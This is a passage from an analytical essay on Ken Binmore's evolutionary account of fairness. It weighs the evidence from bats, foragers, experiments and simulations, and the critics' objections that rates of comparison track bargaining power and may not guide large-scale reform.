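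Binmore offers a reason, which the theorem does not, why people would come to hold the particular rate at which the rules agree. He argues separately for societies with and without an enforcer. The two arguments alone do not require the resulting rates to be equal, but Yaari's result implies that they are. Both kinds of society would then compare people and share things in the same way, provided that they faced the same opportunities for long enough.

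Binmore unifies the three theories if he is right about evolution. Without the evolutionary argument, he has only a set of weights that somebody could choose. Even with it, the unification is a prediction about what people will do, so someone who thinks Adam deserves less than he can bargain for has no reason to change their mind.

The prediction is hard to check while circumstances stay the same. An observer who watched Adam and Eve share 12 units every day for years would always see Adam get 8 and Eve get 4, and couldn't tell whether they were utilitarians, egalitarians or hard bargainers. On the first day with 21 units, Eve would get 4 if they were utilitarians, 9 if they were egalitarians and 7 if they were hard bargainers.

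## What evidence is there that people judge fairness this way?

Binmore claims that the original position grew out of sharing food and that people still use it. The second claim has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, people who judge fairness are, as *Contractualist Moral Cognition* quotes him, "implicitly calculating the agreement that they would reach" behind the veil of ignorance. If they are, psychologists might find signs of the calculation. But in *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) says only that evolution produces the outcome that such a bargain would have produced. On this weak reading, it doesn't matter what people are thinking, so the evidence has to come from how they divide things and how the divisions change.

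### Sharing food as insurance

A vampire bat is likely to die if it goes about sixty hours without feeding, and bats sometimes return from a night's hunting with nothing. As Binmore recounts, the biologist Gerald Wilkinson reported in 1984 that a hungry bat begs from a roostmate, which sometimes regurgitates some of the blood it has drunk, even for a bat that isn't a relative. Bats are much more likely to feed a bat that has fed them before, so one that refuses to share risks going hungry later.

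Binmore regards this as insurance. If each of two bats fails to feed one night in three, and their luck is independent, both fail only one night in nine. People can gain in the same way. Suppose that each day Eve and a neighbour with the same tastes are equally likely to be the one who finds 12 units of food. If the finder keeps everything, Eve's utility is about 3.5 on a good day and zero on a bad one, or 1.7 on average. If they always split the food equally, she gets six units every day, which gives her a utility of about 2.4. Before they knew who would find the food, both would therefore agree to split it.

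In Binmore's account, bargains like this one grew into the original position. But Eve needs no rate of comparison to judge the pact with her neighbour, because she is comparing eating with going hungry, and both would happen to her. Evidence that animals insure each other therefore doesn't show that they weigh one individual's gains against another's. Binmore's explanation for that step is his account of honorary relatives, which he presents as a guess.

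The economist Paul Seabright (2006) writes in *The evolution of fairness norms* that cooperation with unrelated members of the same species is, with minor exceptions, uniquely human. The bats show that insurance can evolve without kinship or language, but they are one of the exceptions. Binmore himself says that their way of sharing differs from ours.

### Sharing among foragers

The evidence comes mostly from hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century. Binmore cites nearly twenty anthropological works on peoples in places as far apart as the Kalahari, Greenland and Siberia. He reports a strong consensus that these societies had no bosses and shared food, especially meat, very equally. Since they lived in such different environments, he infers that humans have an inborn disposition towards fairness norms of this kind.

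Binmore doesn't think foragers share out of generosity. They hoard food when they think they can get away with it. In some societies, Eve may grab some of Adam's food if she thinks he has too much, and he can't resist if the rest of the group agrees with her. People sometimes explain that they are giving something away only to avoid envy, which can lead to worse things. He limits the evidence to societies that lived purely by foraging, because he thinks social arrangements change with the economy.

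The reports fit his egalitarian solution, but they fit other explanations just as well. Two hunters of similar skill and appetite would probably get equal shares whether the band followed a fairness norm, insured its members, avoided envy or had nobody strong enough to take more. We therefore learn very little about rates of comparison from equal shares among similar people. We would learn more from how a band treats people who differ, such as a widow and a young hunter, and from whether their shares change when food becomes scarce. Seabright adds that forager societies can be fairly hierarchical in status even when they share material goods equally, which Binmore doesn't consider.

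### Who goes first at a crossroads?

Sugden's drivers give way to whoever reached the crossroads first, and they don't need a veil of ignorance to do so. When there are queues on both roads, the same rule makes the drivers take turns. Sugden also explains why a driver who jumps the queue seems unfair. Everyone expects the others to follow the rule and loses when somebody breaks it, so people can resent the breach without believing they would have chosen the rule in an ideal bargain. He calls Binmore "too Kantian to be a true disciple of Hume" and thinks Binmore is trying to explain a morality for perfectly rational people instead of the norms we actually find.

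Binmore answers that an equilibrium can be interpreted as the result of either rational choice or evolution. Songbirds sing in early spring as though they had worked out that announcing their territories would prevent needless fights. Birds don't reason this way, but biologists can still use the reasoning to predict what behavior natural selection will eventually produce. A theory of rational bargaining might likewise predict the habits of people who never bargain behind a veil of ignorance.

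This explains why Binmore can use rational choice to describe evolution. It doesn't explain why evolution would lead to his equilibrium rather than Sugden's, since "first come, first served" is also an equilibrium, as is a rule that the larger car goes first.

The crossroads case does little to distinguish the two accounts, because each driver is equally likely to arrive first, so two drivers behind a veil of ignorance would also accept the rule. The accounts would differ if one driver had much more at stake. If people think it unfair not to wave through someone who is rushing a child to hospital, they are comparing gains, which Sugden's rule doesn't do. Most people would probably make way in that case, but not for someone who was late for lunch. That looks like a simple convention with exceptions for very large differences in what is at stake, which needs only a rough rate of comparison.

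### Do fair agreements need people who care about fairness?

In 2006, *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* published three essays on *Natural Justice* with Binmore's reply. In one of them, Seabright argues that Binmore faces a dilemma. If foragers could watch each other closely enough to punish every cheat, they could also have bargained openly, each using whatever power he had. A sense of justice would then have been useless, and probably harmful to anyone who had it. If they could not watch each other closely, a sense of justice might have helped them coordinate, but selfish people would have cheated whenever they were alone. Foraging offers many chances to do this, since hunters split up in the forest and someone who finds honey can eat some and hide the rest.

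Seabright thinks it unlikely that foragers could see enough to punish cheats but met too rarely to bargain. A band needs to meet only occasionally to agree on rules, but enforcing them among selfish people requires someone to observe the cheat, someone else to observe whether the first observer punishes him, and so on.

Binmore replies that fairness evolved before language was good enough for negotiation, so open bargaining was not an alternative. This is a reasonable answer to the first half of the dilemma, but it doesn't explain how the agreements survived when nobody was looking. He answers that people in a small community are easy to watch, and says that his own neighbours in a village enjoyed keeping track of him and his odd visitors. But hunters may be alone for hours, so they are harder to watch than neighbours in a village.

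In *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, the economist Herbert Gintis raises a related problem: cooperation can collapse if people sometimes punish by mistake. Suppose each forager has a one in twenty chance each day of seeming to have cheated when he has not. If a single false alarm ends cooperation forever, two people will cooperate for about ten days on average, but a band of ten will manage only about two and a half. Binmore can reply that real bands start by laughing at a suspected cheat and expel him only as a last resort, so a false alarm does little harm.

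Binmore also rejects Gintis's test of stability. In a repeated game, two strategies can lead to the same behavior until someone cheats, and differ only in how they respond to cheating. As long as nobody cheats, they earn the same, so evolution doesn't remove either one. Binmore thinks we can learn little about where evolution leads from a test that no single strategy could pass. He and the economist Larry Samuelson argue that a population would drift among strategies that give the same payoffs.

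Gintis and Seabright think the missing ingredient is *strong reciprocity*. *Behavioral Game Theory and Sociology* (Gintis 2006) defines strong reciprocators as people who start by cooperating, continue while others do, and punish those who don't, even at a loss to themselves and with nothing to gain from it later. Seabright adds that a few such people can change how everyone behaves, because selfish people will imitate them to win trust. He suggests that laughter, which is hard to fake, helped reciprocators recognise one another, but Binmore replies that any newspaper is full of examples of successful deceit.

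Don Ross defends Binmore in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design* (2006). He argues that Gintis and Seabright overlook the normative requirements Binmore sets for his theory and the different scales at which Binmore models human evolution. According to Binmore, Ross also objects that strong reciprocity would have required a sudden large change in our ancestors. Binmore thinks ordinary reciprocity could have been an intermediate step, but Gintis would then have to accept the repeated-game explanation he wants to replace.

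Binmore says that if his critics are right, he would have to rewrite substantial parts of *Natural Justice* but its essential message would survive. He seems to underestimate how much would change. He derives the egalitarian solution by assuming that nobody can commit to an unequal contract, whereas Seabright thinks reciprocity lets people make such commitments. If Eve feels bound by a contract she would have accepted behind the veil, she may keep to the utilitarian one even when it turns out badly for her. Strong reciprocity could therefore change which division people regard as fair, as well as why they honour it.

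### Learning in the laboratory

Binmore expects game theory to predict well only when a game is simple, the money matters and people have time to learn. Andreozzi (2022) quotes a paper in which Binmore and colleagues illustrate this with Émile Borel, a mathematician who formulated the minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, but decided it was probably false. They saw no point in testing whether ordinary subjects could work out for themselves what Borel had missed.

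Somewhat more than half of subjects cooperate the first time they play the Prisoners' Dilemma. The public goods game is a version of the dilemma for several people, in which each decides how much money to put into a pot. The group gains from every contribution, but each person does better by keeping the money. Binmore cites two surveys of these experiments, and both found that 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing.

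Binmore thinks people cooperate at first in a public goods game because it reminds them of a game they play in everyday life. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger described the public goods game to her research assistants among the Orma in East Africa, they immediately called it the "harambee" game. Harambee is the local custom of collecting contributions for projects such as a school, and villagers enforce it strictly. The Orma gave generously in Ensminger's game even though it included no punishment. Binmore compares this to an inexperienced young jackdaw that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz saw on a marble table, going through the motions of bathing, a habit that evolved for use in water.

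Gintis disagrees. Subjects play differently when experimenters let them build a reputation, so they can evidently tell a single encounter from a lasting relationship. Many will also pay to punish someone who has harmed a third person. He adds that people in modern societies often deal with strangers they won't meet again, so one-off games aren't as unfamiliar as Binmore suggests.

Both sides appeal to the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, but *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* reports that most proposers in hundreds of experiments offer between 40 and 50 per cent. Subjects barely change their behaviour over ten or so rounds, although most stop cooperating in the Prisoners' Dilemma within that time.

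Binmore points out that every split is a Nash equilibrium of this game. If every responder refuses less than four pounds out of ten, a proposer does best to offer four, and a responder who would refuse three loses nothing because nobody offers three. A fairness norm that people bring into the laboratory can therefore last without anyone learning to drop it. Fair offers are compatible with his theory, but by the same argument very unfair ones would be too.

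In another experiment, subjects playing employers could offer high wages, and subjects playing workers could return the favour by working harder than they had to. The economist Ernst Fehr and his colleagues found that workers often did. Binmore looked at the final rounds, when nobody could hope for a later reward, and found that in 16 of the 26 cases where workers could have returned a favour, they made the smallest effort possible. He takes this as a sign that many had been cooperating for selfish reasons. In the other ten cases, however, workers made more effort than they had to.

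In Binmore's own model of such a market, each of the eight employers and nine workers has a one in eight chance of being a reciprocator. A high wage earns the employer 0.9 if the worker makes an effort and nothing if he doesn't, while a low wage always earns 0.1. Selfish workers make an effort until the last round because shirking earlier would end the high wages. Even in the last round, when only reciprocators make an effort, a high wage earns the employer an average of 0.9/8, or about 0.11, so selfish employers still offer it. A few reciprocators can thus sustain cooperation among many selfish people, which is close to what Seabright had argued.

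The two camps also disagree about *inequity aversion*, a dislike of ending up with more or less than others. Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for it and claimed that values estimated from ultimatum games predicted behaviour in other games. Binmore says the data fixed only a range for those values, so choosing particular ones within it used information that a real prediction would have excluded. He adds that no preferences over the two players' money alone fit how people play two-stage ultimatum games. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, call the criticisms he made with Avner Shaked "deeply flawed".

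Gintis and his colleagues also ran experiments in fifteen small-scale societies and found that behavior in the ultimatum game varied much more than in earlier studies of students in different countries. Gintis attributes this variation to the values that people learn, and Binmore to the norms of their everyday games. The variation is consistent with Binmore's claim that rates of comparison differ between cultures. It doesn't show that the original position underlies judgments of fairness in all these societies, which is the more distinctive part of his theory.

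### Do people share gains in proportion?

Binmore finds more direct support in *equity theory*, a body of psychological research that he traces to Aristotle's remark that what is just is what is proportional. He summarizes it as finding that people think a division is fair when each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to that person's social index in the situation. This rule has the same form as his egalitarian solution.

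Equity theory's finding that people consider proportional shares fair can support Binmore's theory only if we know the index beforehand, for example because people who work twice as long are supposed to get twice as much. If we instead infer the index from the shares that people call fair, any division will count as proportional. Even when we know the index beforehand, the finding supports proportional division but doesn't show that the proportions come from empathetic preferences or from bargaining power.

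It also matters whether people keep utility or goods in proportion. When Adam and Eve's supply of food rose from 12 units to 21, the egalitarian rule gave them 12 and 9 at the old rate. Someone who wanted to keep the food in the old proportion of two to one would give them 14 and 7. This is also the Nash division, so it would fit Binmore's theory only after the rate had adjusted. It is easy to confuse the two kinds of proportion in experiments that measure only money or food, because they are the same when each person values every extra unit as much as the last.

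### Choosing a compromise for others

Few experiments have compared the Nash solution with the utilitarian one. In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Moore, Choi and Levine found only one earlier study that did, *Focal points and bargaining* (1993), by Binmore and three colleagues. Moore et al. report that the study examined several rules for combining people's interests, and that participants were harder to push towards the utilitarian answer.

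Moore and colleagues recruited American adults through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They asked participants to imagine a local health department considering three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and to say which was the best compromise. The benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. For example, one proposal might save two groups $101 per visit and the third group $1, while another might save every group $51. The first has a larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has a larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

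The task had four versions, each with 102 participants. In one, people saw only the numbers, and in the others they also saw charts. One chart showed the benefits as areas, so that the utilitarian choice filled the most space. Another showed each proposal as a box, so that the Nash choice had the greatest volume.

| | Numbers only | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Nash proposal when the rules disagreed | 54% | 67–76% |
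| Chose the utilitarian proposal when the rules disagreed | 17% | 11–18% |
| Chose the proposal that both rules recommended | 42% | 64–76% |

Random guessing would give 33 per cent in each row. People clearly preferred the Nash choice, even when they saw the chart that made the utilitarian one look largest. But those who had only the numbers did little better than chance when the rules agreed, so many of them may have found the task confusing.

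We also can't tell from these scenarios whether people like Nash's rule or simply like equal shares, because every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. Leaving ties aside, the two rules can then lead to different choices only when the utilitarian proposal gives two groups 101 and the third 1, and the Nash proposal gives all three 51, so the Nash choice is always the equal one. A second set of scenarios used any whole number from 1 to 101, and people again favoured the Nash choice, although they saw no charts this time.

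Moore and colleagues also considered a rule that adds up the benefits and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Whenever this rule and Nash's gave different answers, participants favoured Nash's. But for some penalty sizes, the two rules always gave the same answer in these scenarios, so a moderate dislike of inequality could explain participants' answers equally well. People don't seem to care only about the worst-off group, as Rawls's rule requires. Moore and colleagues found more support for Nash's rule than for Rawls's, and they cite earlier experiments by Bruner and by Frohlich and colleagues in which people preferred the largest total to the highest minimum.

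For Binmore, the results are mixed. They show that people reject a large total benefit if it leaves one group with almost nothing. But a health department can enforce its decision, and in his theory enforcement leads to utilitarian choices. He could reply that our sense of fairness evolved for small everyday problems, not for public policy. The study also measures every group's benefit in the same units, so participants don't have to work out how one person's dollar or year compares with another's. It therefore doesn't show whether people have rates of comparison or where those rates come from.

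### Simulating the evolution of fairness

Simulations can show whether a taste for fairness would survive among selfish people. Many use the *Nash demand game*, in which two players each demand a share of something and get what they demanded if there is enough for both. Otherwise they get nothing. Skyrms simulated populations in which strategies spread when they earned more than average. Under a broad range of conditions, more starting points led to everyone demanding half than to any other stable state. Martin Nowak and colleagues found that fair offers can evolve in the ultimatum game if proposers know which responders have refused small offers before.

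In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell lets preferences evolve instead of strategies. The players share a fixed amount, say 10 units, and each can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. A selfish player cares only about the amount he gets. A fair-minded player subtracts from her own amount part of the difference between the two players' amounts, whoever gets more. If she subtracts a quarter of the difference, getting 2.5 while her partner gets 7.5 is worth 1.25 to her, and the reverse is worth 6.25.

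Both types have the same three equilibria: they can split the food equally, or either player can get 7.5 while the other gets 2.5. The equilibria alone therefore don't distinguish the two types. Torsell has each pair play repeatedly and learn, with each player choosing the best reply to what the partner has done so far. If a selfish player expects his partner to demand either 5 or 7.5, he demands 5 only if he thinks there is at least an even chance that his partner will too, because he is sure to get 2.5 if he demands that instead. A fair-minded player likes the unequal outcome so little that a chance of about 29 per cent is enough for her to demand 5, so she gives in less readily to a greedy partner.

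Players then reproduce according to how much food they got, not how satisfied they were. Torsell finds that the fair-minded type takes over completely if the population contains some fair-minded players at the start and the type with more food always grows faster. Simulations with finite populations support this result. In an earlier model by Kim and Lee, inequity aversion evolved when players knew each other's type, but not when they were uncertain about it.

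This supports Gintis and Seabright, because it shows how people who care about more than their own gain could do better than selfish ones. It supports Binmore less, because Torsell's fair-minded players want equal amounts of food and so don't need to compare how much the food is worth to each person. His players also start in identical positions, with only two kinds of preference and three possible demands.

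Real bargainers often have unequal alternatives. In Justin Bruner's simulations, such bargainers tend towards the Nash solution, as Binmore would expect in the medium run. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* models individuals who can choose whom to work with, and whose alternatives determine the proportions in which they share. Someone who could get more from another partner can refuse a poor offer and leave. According to the paper, most other models treat fairness as equality and so can't explain why people often think unequal shares are fair. Its own model explains this without a veil of ignorance. If partner choice alone gives people the right proportions, they may feel that a share is fair because they could expect as much elsewhere.

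### What would test Binmore's theory?

Equal sharing and fair offers have too many possible explanations to be strong evidence for Binmore's theory. His more distinctive prediction is that, although comparison rates vary, the fairness norms of all well-established societies respond in the same way to differences in need, ability, effort and social status. For example, people everywhere should think it fair for someone of high status to get a smaller share than someone of lower status, though how much smaller will depend on the culture.

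This is a bold claim, since many societies have given nobles and priests more. Seabright notes that preindustrial farming societies overwhelmingly accepted very unequal theories of justice. He suggests that slavery helps to explain this within Binmore's theory, because slaves can't walk away from an agreement. Binmore doubts that universal principles lie behind the social arrangements that arose after farming began, so he could distinguish those arrangements from the small-scale norms his prediction covers. But researchers would have to decide which norms count before looking at the answers, because otherwise they could dismiss any exception as the wrong kind of norm.

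A second test would check whether rates of comparison follow bargaining power. Suppose Adam and Eve have long shared 12 units at a rate of 4, and Adam then gains a private supply of 3 units that he can use only if they fail to agree. Face-to-face bargaining would now give Adam 9 units instead of 8, and Eve 3 instead of 4. Binmore's theory predicts that their shared rate will gradually fall from 4 to about 3.5. Before the rate starts to fall, the egalitarian rule gives Eve about 2.6 units and the utilitarian rule still gives her 4. Once the rate has finished falling, both rules should give her 3. If Adam and Eve follow a fixed convention of the kind Sugden describes, they may keep sharing 8 and 4 indefinitely.

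The shares alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because Adam might just be using his stronger position. Researchers would have to measure the rate separately, by offering people imaginary gambles on being Adam or Eve. For example, someone who was indifferent between 4 units each and 8 for Adam with 1 for Eve would prefer the second division if their rate fell from 4 to 3.5. If people's answers moved this way after Adam's position improved, and their views of fairness moved with them, Binmore would have evidence that few rival theories could explain. The answers would be hypothetical, since nobody can become Eve, and the change might take years to appear.

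## Does a rate that evolved deserve to be followed?

If researchers ran this test and found that people's rates of comparison follow bargaining power, Binmore would have good evidence for his theory. But many people would take the same finding as a reason to ignore the rates. They would ask why anyone who cares about fairness should give Adam's gains more weight only because he has become stronger.

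The food example shows how large the effect can be. Adam and Eve have long shared 12 units at a rate of four, with 8 for him and 4 for her. Adam then gets some land that he can farm only if they fail to agree. Without an agreement he now has 6 utils instead of none, while Eve still has nothing. Face to face, they would settle on the division that maximises

(xA − 6)xE = (6 − xE²)xE.

This is largest when xE² is 2, so Eve gets 2 units and Adam gets 10. His gain is 4 utils and hers is √2, and the rate that fits this bargain is 4/√2, or about 2.8. One of Adam's utils now counts as more than a third of one of Eve's, up from a quarter, although Eve is as hungry as before.

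The rate is the same whether Adam cleared the land himself, inherited it or drove Eve's family off it. A threat can also change the rate. Suppose he has no land but can have Eve beaten if they fail to agree, and the beating would make her worse off than going hungry by as much as one unit of food would make her better off. Bargaining then gives her about 2.9 units instead of 4, and the rate settles at about 3.4, even if he never carries out the threat.

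Power also affects Eve's share without changing the rate, because Adam's land moves the disagreement point.

| Eve's food | Utilitarian rule | Egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before Adam has the land | 4 | 4 |
| With the land, at the old rate of 4 | 4 | about 1.4 |
| With the land, at the new rate of 2.8 | 2 | 2 |

Under the utilitarian rule, Eve loses nothing until the rate moves, and then she loses half her food. Under the egalitarian rule, she loses most of it at once, because that rule measures gains from a starting point, which is what each would have had without an agreement. She then gets a little back when the rate moves. Anyone who objects to the influence of power therefore has to object to Binmore's starting point as well as to his rates.

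Eve might not complain, because once the rate has adapted she uses it too and agrees that 10 and 2 is fair. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people at the bottom of a society learn to live with their situation, partly to survive, and that utility is therefore a poor guide to how they are doing. Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, sees the same problem in Binmore's theory, since social evolution forms the empathetic preferences that people use to compare themselves with others. Eve's personal preferences may also adapt in the long run. If years of scarcity made her so cautious that the square root of her old utility represented her choices, bargaining would give her only 1.2 units.

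### Binmore's answer

Binmore accepts that people's standards of comparison reflect "the underlying power structure of a society", but he doubts that anyone has a better standard to correct them with. The Greek poet Xenophanes noticed that the Ethiopians gave their gods black skin and flat noses, while the Thracians gave theirs red hair and blue eyes. Binmore thinks that people invent moral authorities in much the same way. He regards the philosopher John Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) as a devastating critique of the idea that morality is independent of human history.

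The example supports him to some extent. The old rate of four, which may look like the true one, dates from a time when neither Adam nor Eve had anything to fall back on. Someone who wants it back therefore prefers one distribution of power to another.

Binmore also argues that fairness depends on power. We picture Justice with a sword as well as a blindfold and scales, and he thinks that without the sword she would be a utopian fantasy. Adam can get 6 utils on his own, so he would reject a norm that gave him 5, whoever recommended it. In Binmore's view, fairness helps people settle on one of the many ways of balancing power, but it never replaced the exercise of power.

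Binmore therefore expects reforms to fail if they ignore the rates people actually use, because nobody will consent to a reform on grounds of fairness if its costs and benefits seem unfair by established custom. Suppose a reformer proposes to move from 10 and 2 to 7 and 5. Adam would lose 3 utils. Eve would gain about 0.8, which is worth 2.3 of Adam's at the shared rate, so both would judge that Adam loses more than Eve gains. Adam could add that he would now gain 1 util from cooperating, while Eve's gain would be worth 6.3. Telling them that the rate ought to be higher won't help, because they have no reason to accept a higher one.

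Binmore doubts that campaigning against slavery would have achieved much in the ancient world, when even Aristotle believed that some peoples were slaves by nature. He thinks the same of calls for women's equality in an age when "the saintly Spinoza" could write that women were naturally inferior. He defends neither arrangement, but he wants reformers to work out which changes they have the power to make before asking which would be best. He thinks Prohibition in the United States shows what happens when they don't. When nearly everybody breaks a law, each person runs little risk of punishment, and harsh penalties for the unlucky few don't deter the rest.

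Binmore also doesn't think that reformers need moral authority. He says that his own hopes for society are accidents of his life and upbringing, but he has them all the same, and he thinks everyone else is in the same position. If enough people with similar hopes are close enough to power, they can change society because they want to.

So reformers can still change the rate indirectly, by changing what people can get if they don't agree. Suppose reformers can't persuade anybody to use a different rate, but they can give Eve somewhere else to go, which is worth one unit of food to her if she and Adam don't agree. Bargaining then gives her about 3.2 units instead of 2, even though Adam keeps his land, and the rate eventually rises from 2.8 to about 3.6. Laws that let a wife own property or leave her husband might work like this, first changing what women could get and later what people thought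 was fair to them.

### How much does feasibility rule out?

Binmore's argument about power rules out less than he suggests. Adam's land guarantees him at least 6 units, but a division of 8 for him and 4 for Eve would still leave him 2 utils better off than alone. If the worst they can do to each other is leave Adam with 6 and Eve with nothing, the folk theorem implies that patient people could keep to 8 and 4 as well as to 10 and 2. A critic can therefore accept that Adam is strong and still ask why a fair division should give him everything he could have bargained for.

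Binmore can reply that 8 and 4 wouldn't last, because somebody would gain by using a slightly different rate and others would copy them. But this reply depends on his conjecture that imitation leads to an empathy equilibrium, which is much less certain than the claim that Adam won't accept 5.

Economists who study taxation often separate what a government values from what it can achieve. They assume it wants to do as much as possible for the worst-off, then ask what it can achieve when people respond to taxes in their own interest. John Harsanyi warned that giving the worst-off absolute priority could lead to extreme redistribution and even civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues answer that the tax models don't produce such extreme results, because incentives protect the rich "better than an army". In these models, power limits what the government can do but doesn't affect how much weight it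 gives to a poor person's gains.

It is also hard to know in advance which reforms a society isn't ready for. *Binmore's Humeanism* (2006) objects that Binmore, like Hume, draws far-reaching conclusions about human nature and social morality from the limited evidence of history. Even Binmore's classical example is less clear than it looks, because some of Aristotle's contemporaries had already rejected the prevailing view of slavery. In the *Politics*, Aristotle defends slavery against people who said it was contrary to nature and rested on force.

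Those people may not have been wasting their time, even though they didn't end slavery. If people copy the rates of those they admire, as Binmore holds, an admired person who treats slaves' interests as equal to anyone else's may shift the rate slightly, long before a law could change. Binmore is probably right that moral argument alone rarely defeats a powerful interest, but he gives no reason why it couldn't help to defeat one.

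### Can a rate be mistaken?

A moral realist thinks that some things are right or good regardless of what anyone believes. If there is a fact about how much a meal benefits Eve, a society can be wrong about it. The rate's fall from 4 to 2.8 looks like a clear example of such an error, since Adam's new land can't have made Eve's meals matter less to her.

Binmore never claimed that the rate measures how much people benefit. But the person with a spare ticket for a Mozart concert wanted to know which friend would enjoy it more, and can't learn that from a rate that depends on which friend has the better bargaining position. Someone who wants to do the most good has no reason to follow such a rate, except where ignoring it would provoke resistance.

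Binmore's better argument against realists is to ask how they would discover the correct rate. Cultures could use different rates even if one rate is correct, just as people disagreed for centuries about whether the earth moved. But astronomers eventually made observations that settled that question, and it isn't obvious what would settle a dispute about the rate. John Broome, who is sure that we can compare people's well-being, thinks the comparison must rest on something other than preferences. A realist who agrees with him has to say what that is and how to measure it.

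Utilitarians have a similar difficulty. According to Ślepowroński, the philosopher Christoph Schmidt-Petri points out that a classical utilitarian would set the social indices equal, whereas Binmore leaves them to social evolution. But equal indices mean nothing without a common unit of welfare. With such a unit, a utilitarian could say that the adapted rate was wrong and by how much.

A Rawlsian would object to using such rates at all. Rawls didn't think that social institutions should compare how well people's lives go by any particular idea of a good life, so he compared their shares of primary goods, such as income and opportunities. He would also have asked whether Adam should have the land, since the parties in his original position choose the basic institutions that decide who owns what. Binmore takes the status quo as the disagreement point, so Adam's land counts in his favour from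 the start. Rawls designed the original position to remove the influence of status as far as possible. According to Ślepowroński, Qizilbash argues that Binmore defeats this purpose by letting people bring into it rates that have adapted to inequalities of power.

Binmore could say that he has described how people use the original position, while Rawls described how he would like them to use it. That is a fair account of the difference, but it gives a Rawlsian no reason to adopt Binmore's view.

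### Can a society improve when its rates change?

Suppose Adam loses his land and the rate climbs back from 2.8 to 4. We can try to tell whether Adam and Eve's society became fairer by adding up the benefits at each rate, measured in Adam's utils.

| | 10 for Adam, 2 for Eve | 8 for Adam, 4 for Eve |
|---|---|---|
| At a rate of 2.8 | 14 | about 13.7 |
| At a rate of 4 | about 15.7 | 16 |

The change made things worse by the old rate but better by the new one. If the land came back, people would again judge the change a decline beforehand and an improvement afterwards. Every society whose rate has fully adapted will prefer its own division to the other society's, so we can't use these rates to decide which change was progress.

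If a change benefits everyone, people can agree that it is an improvement without using a rate to compare their gains. Binmore gives the example of the Stag Hunt, a game in which Adam and Eve get 4 each if both play dove and 2 each if both play hawk. If one plays hawk and the other dove, the hawk gets 3 and the dove gets nothing. Both would gain by moving together from hawk to dove, but even this reform may fail. Adam gains if Eve plays dove whatever he intends to do himself, so she learns nothing from his promise to cooperate.

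Abolishing slavery was not an improvement of this kind, because it made the slave owners worse off. Binmore can say that he and the freed slaves prefer a society without slavery, and that he would use whatever power he had to prevent its return, but not that the owners were mistaken about fairness if they applied their society's rate correctly. Many people will think this leaves out the most important thing about slavery. Binmore would answer that they feel strongly about it, as he does, and that calling the feeling a moral fact adds nothing.

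Hédoin (2018), in *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism*, argues that Binmore's account is vulnerable to a moral sceptic. If people accept that their beliefs about fairness came about as Binmore describes, they no longer have a clear reason to think those beliefs are justified. Hédoin concludes that defending the beliefs as useful conventions reduces morality to mere patterns of behaviour and leaves nothing special about fairness. He prefers versions of conventionalism that emphasise people's reasons for establishing a convention.

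Those reasons matter in Eve's case. Drivers who learn that keeping to the left is arbitrary can carry on doing it, because nobody would gain from a change. If Eve learns that the rate fell because Adam got some land, she still has a reason to accept 2 units, since she gets nothing without an agreement. But she no longer has a reason to think that 2 units is all she should ask for. Learning Binmore's explanation of the rate may therefore make the rate less stable, at least among those who do badly out of it.

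### From washing dishes to reforming a state

Binmore says that our sense of fairness evolved for questions such as who washes the dishes tonight, and "did not evolve for use on such a grand scale" as the problems of a nation state. Yet in *Natural Justice* he says that he would like people to use the original position to guide large reforms, as Rawls envisaged. He adds that they must use it the same way they do for small problems, or it will lose its power to solve anything. This means keeping the rates they already have.

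In 2025 Ślepowroński argued that Binmore's theory, even if true, undermines this proposal. Binmore repeatedly warns against generalising from small, close-knit groups to whole societies. He also thinks people who cooperate in one-off laboratory games are applying fairness outside the setting in which it evolved. Ślepowroński sees no reason why the same warning shouldn't apply to national policy.

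Ślepowroński points out that nearly all of Binmore's foragers eat what they find within a few days. A society that farms and stores food has to reward people for work that brings benefits much later, and compulsory sharing might leave everyone poorer. Most surviving foragers also live in harsh places where a failed experiment could mean starvation, so their customs may be unusually rigid. Binmore himself says that culture has overwritten some of our inherited habits and made us more productive. Ślepowroński asks why we should want to reverse this. He also complains that Binmore doesn't say what his proposal would involve, such as higher taxes on the rich or a different health system.

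Binmore can, without contradicting himself, warn that habits from small groups won't automatically work in large ones and still suggest deliberately adapting one of them. But he would need to show that the adapted version could last, and Ślepowroński is right that Binmore hasn't shown this.

Ślepowroński also objects that Binmore doesn't compare fairness with the alternatives. Large societies also coordinate through markets, laws, hierarchies and the imitation of prestigious people. Millions of strangers coordinate through prices without imagining being one another, and in a disaster people turn to whoever can give quick orders. These are good reasons not to rely on fairness for everything, but the alternatives don't always settle what's fair. A farmer may use prices to decide what to grow, but how much he can buy depends on what he already owns, so power affects market outcomes too. A commander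 can order an evacuation quickly, but people may still argue afterwards about whose street she should have evacuated first.

Don Ross had more faith in Binmore's theory as a guide to politics. In *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*, published nineteen years before Ślepowroński's article, he argued that an extended version of the theory could help people choose between socialism and "whiggery", Binmore's name for his own political programme. Ross's point about the different scales in Binmore's account of evolution may answer critics of that account, but a state that wants to use fairness still has to decide whose rate to apply.

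If rates vary with the occasion, as Binmore expects, a family may have one rate for sharing dinner and another for sharing housework, and neither fits a pension system. Citizens who have never had to agree with each other on how to divide pensions may have no common rate for doing so. The government would then have to choose one, and if it adopted the rate of the most influential group, the power objection would apply directly to that choice.

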